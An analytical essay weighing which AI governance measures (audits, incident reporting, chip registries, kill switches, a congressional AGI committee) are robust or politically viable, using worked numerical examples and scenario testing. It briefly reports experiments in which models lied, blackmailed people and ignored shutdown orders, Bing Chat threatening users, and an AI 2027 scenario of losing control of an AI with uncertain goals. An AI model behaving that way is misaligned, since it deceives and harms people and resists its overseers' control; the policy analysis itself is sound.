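# Which AI governance measures are uncontroversial enough to advocate now

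## What the question asks and what "uncontroversial" can mean

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. Many people who fear a catastrophe from these models want governments to act but cannot say which law they want, and they disagree about whether any law is clearly worth asking for today.

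A 2022 exchange shows the disagreement in its simplest form. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%, but wrote that the field was "not yet at the point of knowing what policies would be useful" for governments to adopt. Eleven days later, a commenter who worked on AI policy and signed as weeatquince objected. The commenter feared readers would conclude that policy work had no value yet and that the people doing it did not know what they were doing. The commenter also argued that governments were already writing AI policy, so staying away meant losing chances to improve it.

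The best example from the commenter, weeatquince, came from Hilton's own article. Hilton had written that it would help tremendously to "sandbox" an advanced AI, meaning to keep it in a training environment with no access to the outside world until its developers were very confident that it would do no harm. "That is a policy!" weeatquince replied. The US government was then drafting non-binding guidance for AI companies, and weeatquince was helping to press for a recommendation that developers sandbox and test any system that can improve itself and would be dangerous if it went wrong.

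The example shows that Hilton's sentence was too sweeping, but it shows less than the commenter wanted. A mistaken line in voluntary guidance would do little harm. A law on sandboxing would need a definition of a system that "can improve itself", an inspector and a penalty, and nobody in the thread offered those. The commenter also pointed to a database of more than 250 policy proposals, which shows that there are many ideas but not which of them are good.

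80,000 Hours has since moved some way towards its critic's position. In *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, Qureshi (2025) announced a replacement for the 2022 article. The new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, lists eight governance approaches, including audits, liability law, whistleblower protection and control of computing resources. The organisation says these "could help", and adds that it is hard to know if or when a pause in building larger models would be a good idea.

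### What advocates ask for, and why companies may not do it unasked

Policy advocates try to persuade lawmakers, usually to do something specific, such as sponsor a bill, change a clause or vote no. Some work for charities or research institutes, others for trade associations. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, while a new group called Irreplaceable campaigns to halt frontier development. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

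The heads of AI companies talk about the dangers themselves, but the usual argument for involving the law is that their companies would bear only part of the damage. Suppose that a new model would earn its developer $10 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the earnings. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and releasing the model looks profitable. This invented example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, which counts in favour of release. For human extinction, the gap between the expected damage and the company's expected loss is wider still, since no court could make anyone pay afterwards.

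Competition makes this worse. A developer that waits may lose its place to one that does not, and governments that see AI as a source of power have the same worry about each other. 80,000 Hours adds that a company may race ahead because it thinks its rival's plans are more dangerous than its own. Good intentions do not prevent this, and neither does a promise that a company can drop when a rival gains on it. That is the standard complaint against the voluntary accord on audits and internal checks that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026.

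All this depends on the risk being real, and 80,000 Hours concedes that some people find the arguments for extreme risk completely unpersuasive. Even for people who accept those arguments, the incentive argument is only a reason to want some outside rule. It doesn't help them choose which one.

### Three tests in one word

When people call a measure uncontroversial, they may mean that specialists like it, that it could pass, or that it is unlikely to do harm. Advocates switch between these claims, so each needs its own name.

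Expert agreement means that people who study AI risk agree a measure is good. Political agreement means that a measure has enough support across parties and affected interests to become law and last. Colorado's AI Act, for example, passed in 2024 but did not last. The state faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the US Justice Department, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement without many of the original safety and testing duties, as a privacy group complained in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

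A robust measure is one that people can expect to help, or at least not to harm, in every scenario they consider plausible. Robustness depends on the worst case, so it is a stricter standard than a good result on average. Suppose four scenarios are equally likely, and a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points in three of them but raises it by one point in the fourth. The measure cuts the risk by 1.25 points on average, but it is not robust because it does harm in the fourth scenario.

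A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. A Utah bill had the kind of content that safety specialists recommend but failed politically. Sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, it would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A Utah House committee approved it unanimously. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition outweighed both the committee's support and Fiefia's popularity with voters, who in June chose him over a sitting senator of his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%.

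Limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China are closer to the reverse case. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House and the leader of the House Democrats, who rarely agree, both backed adding such limits to the annual defence bill. Whether the limits reduce existential risk depends on what the main danger is. They should help if it is a reckless project in a rival state, but they might make things worse if it is a race in which each side cuts corners out of fear of the other.

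Safety research, which a government could fund now, also shows that a measure with expert support may not be robust. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, 70% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. The survey covered AI researchers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about people who study the risk. Yet a reader of the 2022 profile, writing as Sjlver, asked whether such work might do net harm. Sjlver argued that better tools for understanding a model's inner workings make companies more confident in it, so they release powerful models sooner. Not knowing whether a measure would lower or raise the risk on balance is called sign uncertainty.

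A colleague of Hilton's replied that people who aim at a goal will usually move things towards it, even if they sometimes move away from it by mistake, and that doing nothing was unlikely to be best while AI advanced regardless. That is a reasonable argument about average effects, but Sjlver's objection still holds as a point about robustness, because the work fails that test if it backfires in even one plausible scenario.

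Robustness also has weaknesses as a test. The result depends on which scenarios people list, and a law too weak to change anything passes the test easily because it harms nobody.

### How a proposal becomes law in the United States

Most of the measures in dispute are American, and advocates often call a text a "bill" when it has no legal standing. The earliest public stage is a discussion draft. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted to collect comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

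After a member introduces a bill, it gets a number and goes to a committee, a group of members who handle one subject. The committee can amend the bill, approve it or take no action, and most bills get no further. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a very powerful AI system. It had a sponsor from each party when it was introduced in July 2026. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

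If a committee approves a bill, the leaders of the chamber may schedule a floor vote, a vote of all its members. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. Members therefore like to attach their text to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the defence bill with its proposed chip limits.

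States have been far more active than Congress on AI legislation. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia defends this as experimentation that Congress can learn from. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, replies that companies then face conflicting rules, such as a duty to check users' ages and limits on keeping the data needed to do so.

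Congress can settle such conflicts by preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal rule, while a federal floor lets them demand more but not less. Much of the argument over AI bills is about which to write. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to the headline page of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June 2026 draft had a three-year freeze, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI. By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of that draft, to set a federal floor.

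An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considers "onerous". He could not repeal those laws by order, as Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, pointed out within days, according to Broadband Breakfast. Only Congress or a court can set a state law aside.

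In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the member states' ministers must both agree to it. If the law is a regulation, it then applies directly in every member state. In the United Kingdom, the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so an advocate mainly needs to persuade ministers.

### Four positions, and the state of play

Some advocates would push a short list of measures now, because governments are legislating anyway and a decent list exists. Others would push only measures that hold up when tested against many scenarios, because most proposals might be as likely to harm as to help. The grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser voiced this doubt in 2021. Those who want a halt or a ban won't settle for audits and disclosure, which they consider far too weak for the danger. Others would wait, because they think a law written too early may be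 costly, wrong and hard to undo.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, though several states have their own laws. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier proposals, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. There is still no consensus on which ideas belong in a final bill. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass their summer bill before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over on 3 January 2027.

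## The case for pushing a short list of measures now

Jason Green-Lowe made a detailed case for acting now in a series of essays that began in May 2025. He was a former product-safety litigator who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobby group that asked Congress for binding safety laws. He argued that the field knew enough to choose some measures and should spend less on research and more on advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe had a financial interest in this conclusion, since CAIP was running out of money and he was appealing for donations. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of funds.

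### A second opinion before release

Green-Lowe starts from the usual incentive argument that a developer would bear only part of the damage from a bad release. He thinks the same imbalance once led companies to sell cars without seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire.

Green-Lowe argues that someone other than the chief executive should have a say before a developer releases a billion-dollar model. This could be an insurer who has to price the risk, an auditor or regulator who examines the developer's work, an in-house safety researcher whose legal protection lets them object without fear of being fired, or an in-house lawyer who warns that the release might lead to an expensive lawsuit. He thinks any of these would improve on the status quo, in which an executive can release a model whenever they are tempted to.

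Critics reply that nobody understands advanced AI well enough to regulate it. Green-Lowe answers that "radical uncertainty" is a reasonable position only at the very beginning of a field. It might have been premature for Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, to propose a law on biodiversity, because biologists were still arguing about what distinguished one species from another. People today can protect a wetland without settling that argument. By 2025, Green-Lowe says, researchers knew why training does not automatically give a model humane goals, and in experiments they had caught models lying, blackmailing people and ignoring orders to shut down. He thinks some regulation is warranted whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2027 or 2047.

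The wetland comparison is weaker than it looks. Ecologists can count the species in protected and unprotected wetlands, but nobody has measured whether an audit law makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Almost all of Green-Lowe's evidence is about the danger rather than the remedies.

He does, however, put the burden of proof on anyone who still doubts the case for safety rules, saying they should name a specific cost that might outweigh the benefits. CAIP estimated that its own strict proposal would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. Green-Lowe compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from AEI, a free-market think tank, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". Even so, CAIP's estimate could be a hundred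 times too low and Green-Lowe's figure for the benefit would still exceed the cost.

The bigger weakness is that he assumed the 0.1%. If a badly designed law raised the chance of a billion deaths by 0.1%, the same arithmetic would give a trillion-dollar loss. The calculation therefore helps only people who already know whether a measure raises or lowers the risk.

Green-Lowe considers several ways a law might backfire. Some fear that developers would leave the country, but he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called threats to leave "just theater". Others fear that red tape would leave the market to a few giants. Green-Lowe answers that a company able to spend $1 billion on training can afford $1 million for an audit. He accepts that a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, may go out of date. But he would rather have some years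 of protection than none, and he expects the technology to become harder to keep up with, so waiting would not make the law easier to draft.

He also thinks that waiting would not avoid a political fight. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, who would notice a safety bill whenever it was introduced. There is also little time to spare. He estimated that a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might produce working rules 29 months later, in October 2027, after Congress had voted and an agency had hired staff and written the details. On the same schedule, a very popular bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect around May 2029.

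### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Green-Lowe needs a list of measures to push, and one of the best-known lists came from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board. Two years after voicing his doubts, he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a set of measures he guessed would reduce existential risk on average. He thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because so many specialists feared an extremely bad outcome.

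His ideas work in different ways:

| Purpose | Muehlhauser's ideas |
|---|---|
| Keep dangerous models from spreading | Control exports of frontier models; require strict security at developers; fund research on defensive information security |
| See who holds computing power, and be able to cut it off | Require security features on advanced chips; track those chips and license large clusters; create means of rapid shutdown |
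| Check models before they do harm | License the development of frontier models; require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor |
| Learn from failures and make developers pay for them | Require incident reports; clarify developers' legal liability |
| Improve safety methods | Fund particular kinds of safety research; let developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |

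Muehlhauser wanted export controls to cover some remote access too, because an outsider can collect a large model's answers and use them to train a smaller model that performs about as well. His shutdown proposal includes a simple power switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres lacked one, and its absence had made a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg worse. Incident reports could go to a regulator in confidence, as in aviation, so that officials learn from close calls as well as disasters.

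Muehlhauser warned that none of his ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might turn out to do more harm than good after further analysis or in practice. He knew of none that was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately. Many experts supported each idea and many opposed it, and he said that his post should not convince anyone. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), rejected several of the ideas outright.

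Lawmakers have since made the most progress on the lighter ideas. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the European Union's AI Act required incident reporting and documentation of developers' security measures. Later that year, California passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. The June 2026 discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act would make developers disclose safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. CAISI would also license independent organisations to audit the development of large models, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft includes whistleblower protections, which were not on Muehlhauser's list, and would establish CAISI in statute.

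Members of Congress have also drafted bills that cover parts of the hardware ideas. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 covers emergency shutdown. The ideas for supporting safety work have received less attention. In 2025, Green-Lowe knew of no draft antitrust waiver that an official could sign, and he had seen no proposal to repeat a 2023 federal allocation of $20 million for safety research.

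CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across state and foreign bills. Modest bills that match what companies already do have become law, while stricter ones have stalled. The politics has also moved in the advocates' favour. IAPP's *A View from DC* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as one of the few subjects on which AI legislation gained ground that year.

This counts as progress for a strategy of pushing measures that can pass. But Muehlhauser's ideas depend on one another. He wrote that strict security rules would be hard to implement unless the government tracked and licensed frontier models, and that developers could evade much of the system by using undeclared computing power. Legislatures have mostly adopted the reporting duties without the licences, so they may get less from the list than he expected.

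### Rules that produce evidence

A separate argument for reporting duties is that they would supply missing evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, in 2024, he said that policy had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that much of this evidence will never appear unless a law requires it.

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about the dangers of their AI systems. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email can help the other side win a lawsuit. The lack of published evidence of danger is therefore only a weak reason to think these systems are safe.

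Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is no reason to postpone a label, since people learn what is in the food from the label.

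They list 15 process objectives. Nine are duties to document things or have them assessed. For instance, developers would register frontier models, report on risks, commission an outside assessment and record how they would shut a system down. The other six include whistleblower protection, incident reports and a public institute to study the risks. One objective would let courts compare a developer's records with those of its rivals. A company with worse records would be in a weaker position if sued, which gives it a reason to improve its practices before anything goes wrong. By the same tally, the European Union had nine of the 15 in place in February 2025 and five more partly in place. The United States had one, its AI Safety Institute.

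Pushing a short list of measures now is attractive because people who doubt that AI poses severe risks and people who expect such risks can support the same rule. Thomas Woodside of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued this in 2024 when he defended the part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that required developers of very large models to report safety test results to the government. Woodside wrote that companies would have lost little if the severe risks never appeared, because they were probably running the tests anyway, and that the government would get an early warning if the risks did appear. He also warned that a later president could rescind the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

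Casper and colleagues overstate the case when they call their objectives "fully risk-agnostic". The argument is strongest for people who are unsure how dangerous AI is and whose minds a bad test result could change. People who are certain that AI poses no serious danger gain nothing from the reports and still bear the burden of them, while those certain of catastrophe already have enough evidence and want to stop the work.

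How much a reporting rule reveals also depends on its design. Woodside noted that Biden's order left it unclear whether companies had to run safety tests or only to report the ones they ran. A duty only to report could backfire, because a company that fears an embarrassing result can avoid it by testing less. Casper and colleagues' own point about lawyers and engineers' emails suggests that some companies would do this.

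Opponents also suspect that disclosure is a first step towards heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it may be, but say that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. They see no reason to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

### What a check is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of releases are dangerous and a check before release finds 60% of those. The check then catches a dangerous model in 1.2% of all releases (0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012). If the developer fixes or withholds every model that fails, the check is worth its cost when the harm avoided each time is more than about 83 times the cost of one check (1 ÷ 0.012). If the developer acts on only half of the findings, the check prevents harm in 0.6% of releases, and the harm avoided each time must be more than about 167 times the cost.

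If an audit costs $1 million, the figure Green-Lowe gives, the harm would have to exceed $83 million or $167 million. Both sums are small compared with the harm from the disasters he has in mind.

False alarms make the check more expensive. Suppose that it also fails 5% of the safe models, and that each needless delay costs $20 million. If the developer acts on every alarm, needless delays affect 4.9% of releases and add $980,000 to the average cost of a check, nearly doubling it. The harm avoided then has to exceed these amounts:

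| | No false alarms | 5% of safe models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts on every alarm | $83 million | $165 million |
| Developer acts on half of them | $167 million | $248 million |

False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. In this example only about one alarm in five is real, and a developer that has had several false ones will be quicker to dismiss the next. It is then likely to act on a smaller share of findings, which raises the break-even point again.

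A sceptic will object that 2% is too high, so suppose instead that one release in a million is dangerous. Without false alarms, and with a developer that always acts, a $1 million check now pays only if the harm it could prevent exceeds about $1.7 trillion. A billion deaths, at Green-Lowe's value of $1 million each, come to $1,000 trillion, so the check still pays. This is a strong reply to people who call audits a waste of money, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of the calculation, because with harms that large almost any cheap measure would pass if people assumed it worked even slightly.

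The example also assumes that the check changes nothing else. Suppose developers become less careful because an auditor is there to catch their mistakes, and the share of dangerous releases rises from 2% to 5%. If the auditor catches 60% of them, the other 40% get through, which is 2% of all releases. The public is then as exposed as before, despite the money spent on audits. Competition can have a similar effect, because stopping one dangerous model prevents very little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one a month later.

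Checks may still be a good idea, but Green-Lowe's claim that any second opinion is better than none is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it could be wrong.

### Which check, and who acts on it

Even if the prediction is right, the argument supports a whole family of measures without showing which is best. The insurer, the auditor, the regulator and the company lawyer would find different shares of the dangerous models, and they have very different powers to stop a release. The lawyer works for the developer, which can ignore the lawyer's advice. An insurer can refuse cover, but that matters only if the law requires cover and sets the minimum high enough. Green-Lowe admits that CAIP never worked out what that minimum should be.

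The response to a bad finding matters as much as the finding itself. Green-Lowe himself made this point about Biden's order, under which a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway. A commenter on one of his essays replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong incentive to get better ones. That is plausible when the company cares about its reputation with officials or fears what they might do next, but the effect is likely to be weak if the reports are secret and the officials have no powers.

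The fuller proposals include those powers. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would have required developers to obtain permits based on private audits, under a dedicated government office. Green-Lowe explained that the office could block a model if the audit looked inadequate. Woodside wrote in 2024 that early warning "helps little if there can be no response to it", and suggested that Congress give the government authority, perhaps for a limited time, to halt a dangerous system. But a power to halt is substantive regulation, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to wait before adopting that kind of measure. Their argument for record-keeping therefore cannot justify it.

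People who want action now also disagree about particular measures, including ones that sound harmless. CAIP supported bills for a national AI research resource, a publicly funded pool of computing power that academics could use to examine models independently. Muehlhauser had deliberately left the same idea off his list because he guessed that it would speed up AI research in general and let more people train dangerously large models. Within a year, he had also gone from weakly supporting subsidies for American chip factories and AI research to weakly opposing them, because he had come to think they would probably bring powerful AI sooner.

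Both men fear an AI catastrophe and want the law to address it, yet they reached opposite views on a bill that CAIP expected to pass easily. Nick Marsh found the same difficulty when he worked with AI Futures, which writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, he writes that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a scenario.

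## The case that most proposals could harm as easily as help

Before Luke Muehlhauser drew up his twelve ideas, he had trouble finding enough AI governance work worth funding. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in the field, and in 2021 he explained why it was going more slowly than he wanted. There were too few suitable people. He guessed that only a few thousand people in the world prioritized humanity's long-run future, and few of those had the skills for AI policy. He also didn't know what to ask them to achieve. He was looking for intermediate goals, such as "require incident reports", that were more specific than "reduce existential risk" but less specific than a single action.

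After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, Muehlhauser found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk, and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and therefore more opinions. He did consider a few goals clearly worthwhile, but the examples he gave, which were particular lines of research on making AI systems do what their designers want and raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex system is safe, are not laws.

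### Why an advocate needs to know the sign

Advocates have to tell legislators how to vote before researchers have settled whether slower AI progress is safer. That disagreement affects almost everything an advocate might ask for. Licences and compulsory tests slow developers down a little, while subsidies for chip factories speed them up. The delay from tests is an added benefit if slower progress is safer, but it could cancel out whatever the tests achieve if slower progress is more dangerous, perhaps because careful developers lose their lead to reckless ones.

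Doubt about whether a proposal would help or harm also reduces the expected benefit of getting it passed. Suppose a law would either cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points or raise it by two, and an advocate thinks it is 55% likely to help. On average the law cuts the risk by only 0.2 points (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2). If further research raised the advocate's confidence to 75%, the average benefit would be a full point, five times as much. On these made-up numbers, the law is worth studying before lobbying for it, which goes against Green-Lowe's complaint that the field has too many researchers. But this depends on the research succeeding, and Muehlhauser wrote that several people, himself included, had tried for years to work out which goals were good, and it wasn't clear that they knew much more than when they started.

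Clear goals would also have let him fund people who did not share his fears. An engineer can design better security for a data centre, and a senator can vote for it, without fearing human extinction. An advocate without a clear goal can only try to persuade people of the danger, which is slower and gives them no measure to vote for.

In 2021, Muehlhauser therefore advised people to gain skills and credibility while waiting for the situation to become clearer. He guessed that the period in which people would make the most important decisions about AI would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. The start of that range has now passed, so there may be little time left to wait.

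One commenter doubted that the work was as hard as claimed. They had seen hardly anyone take even the basic steps, such as listing plausible goals, describing several near futures and checking how each goal would fare in them.

### Testing a proposal with a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, offers a method for doing this. The project is a nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which companies automate AI research in 2027 and things go badly wrong.

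A supporter applies scenario scrutiny to a proposal by writing a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the supporter asks what happens next and whether everyone is doing what best serves their own interests. If a government in the story keeps a promise it would gain by breaking, the plan depends on luck. Being unable to write such a story is a cause for concern about the proposal.

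The paper tests this on a liability law that makes AI developers pay for any harm their models cause, using the scenario in *AI 2027*. An American company called OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its own research fiftyfold, but it isn't sure that Agent-4 has the goals it was meant to have. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but switching Agent-4 off would slow its research and let DeepCent take the lead. The liability law doesn't resolve this dilemma. It may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but OpenBrain is using Agent-4 only inside the company, and nobody will be able to sue after an AI takeover.

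The paper accepts two replies. Someone whose main worry is criminals misusing AI can point out that the courts would still exist afterwards, so liability could work. Someone else can say that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. For a modest measure like that, the paper suggests that its supporter imagine it in the future they think most likely. If the measure doesn't change how that future ends, the supporter should look for one where it does, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to change the story to reach it.

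The liability example is weaker evidence than it may seem for uncertainty about whether a measure would help or harm. The law in the story doesn't help, but it doesn't hurt either, so it could still be robust. The example is an argument that liability is too weak.

The method's effect on the authors' own plan is a better argument for using it. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could program better than people. While writing the story, they noticed that neither country would be able to check whether the other was cheating, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

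### Plans A to D

Nick Marsh applied the same approach to American policy in a guest post on the project's blog, and most of its staff tentatively agreed with him. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Marsh sorts the ways it might arrive into four plans:

| Plan | Who sets the pace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
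| A | The United States and China, by agreement | Both slow down, and each checks that the other is not training models beyond the agreed limits |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | It builds a lead of a year or more, sabotages projects that won't cooperate, and spends the lead on safety research |
| C | One or more companies that are somewhat worried about safety | They gather computing power and get ahead, hoping to use the time they gain for safety work later |
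| D | Companies racing each other | The leading company is unconcerned, and only a handful of its employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks the existential risk under Plan A would be roughly half that under Plan B, and that Plans C and D would be worse still, but he gives no calculation. He thinks C or D is the most likely and A the least likely. He therefore looks for measures that make A or B more likely without doing damage if the world ends up with C or D.

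Many popular ideas fail this test because they strengthen America's position if talks with China fail. That can make a deal more or less likely, depending on how keen each side already is. If America wants a deal and China is stalling, a stronger American position may bring China to the table. But if both are nearly ready to sign, making the race safer for America gives it less reason to agree. Marsh is therefore unsure about export controls on chips, preparations to sabotage foreign data centres and a government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI.

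His two priorities are for officials to understand what the companies are building and for the country to be ready to coordinate with its rivals. He fully supports only a few specific measures: a new congressional committee, a registry of AI chips, and a ready plan to convert data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. He also wants the government to start planning now for a narrow deal that would let each country see the other's AI progress and check its large data centres, but would not limit what America could build.

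### A committee that could ask questions

The committee would be a Joint Select Committee on AGI, a small temporary body with members from both the House and the Senate. Marsh suggests giving it two years to investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for very fast progress. It would have its own specialist staff and could subpoena the heads of AI companies to testify or hand over documents. It could also handle confidential and classified information, which members cannot easily discuss in open session.

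Marsh prefers a new committee because the existing ones are large and overworked, and few of their members know the subject. He likes Congress for the job because its members hold many different views and it changes less abruptly than a presidential administration. No single person could take control of AI using what the committee learned.

The idea has some prominent supporters, but the people who could make it happen have not committed to it. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, declined in October 2026 to rule out a select panel on AI. In November, Semafor reported that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to keep the subject for themselves. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken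 a public position.

House members from both parties have set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and investigate what went wrong when an AI system fails or is compromised, relying on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Because a caucus is an informal group, it cannot issue subpoenas, the power Marsh most wanted the committee to have.

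Whether even a committee, which seems about as harmless as a measure can be, would help or harm depends on a judgement that people dispute. Politicians who learn that AGI may be close could decide to negotiate with China or to beat it. Marsh can accept the second outcome because he prefers a race led by the government to one led by companies. Someone with the opposite preference should be less keen on alerting Congress. Marsh also admits that hiring more AI experts into the government might help officials pass bad rules or concentrate power, but he considers this a minor drawback.

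### When better security might backfire

Strict security at AI companies, one of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, is a clearer example of a sensible measure that could do harm. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Marsh discusses security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. He agrees that it would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but he lists it among the ideas he is unsure about.

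He gives two reasons why better security at AI companies could do harm. A company that nobody can spy on can develop dangerous AI without anyone noticing. As he puts it, "bad security is kind of like transparency". Better security could also speed up the race, because a company has less reason to spend billions on being first if it expects rivals to steal its models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict security cuts existential risk by four percentage points if theft is the main danger, but adds three points if secret development is. If *p* is the probability that theft is the main danger, strict security reduces risk on average when 4*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who puts *p* at 50% should support strict security because they would expect it to cut the risk by 0.5 points, while someone who puts *p* at 40% should oppose it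 because they would expect it to raise the risk by 0.2 points.

The two people in this example barely disagree about the world, yet they would lobby on opposite sides. Nobody can measure the probability of theft to within ten percentage points, so more debate may not lead them to agree.

Changing the measure might win both people's support. Suppose the same law also required companies to let outside inspectors see what they were developing, and this reduced the harm in the second case from three points to one. The law would then help on average as long as theft was more than 20% likely to be the main danger (1 ÷ 5), and both people could support it. It still would not be robust, but advocates who can't settle a disagreement about the future can sometimes write a law whose benefits depend less on who is right.

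### What *AI 2040* adds

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario that works out Plan A year by year. In its announcement, the project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040.

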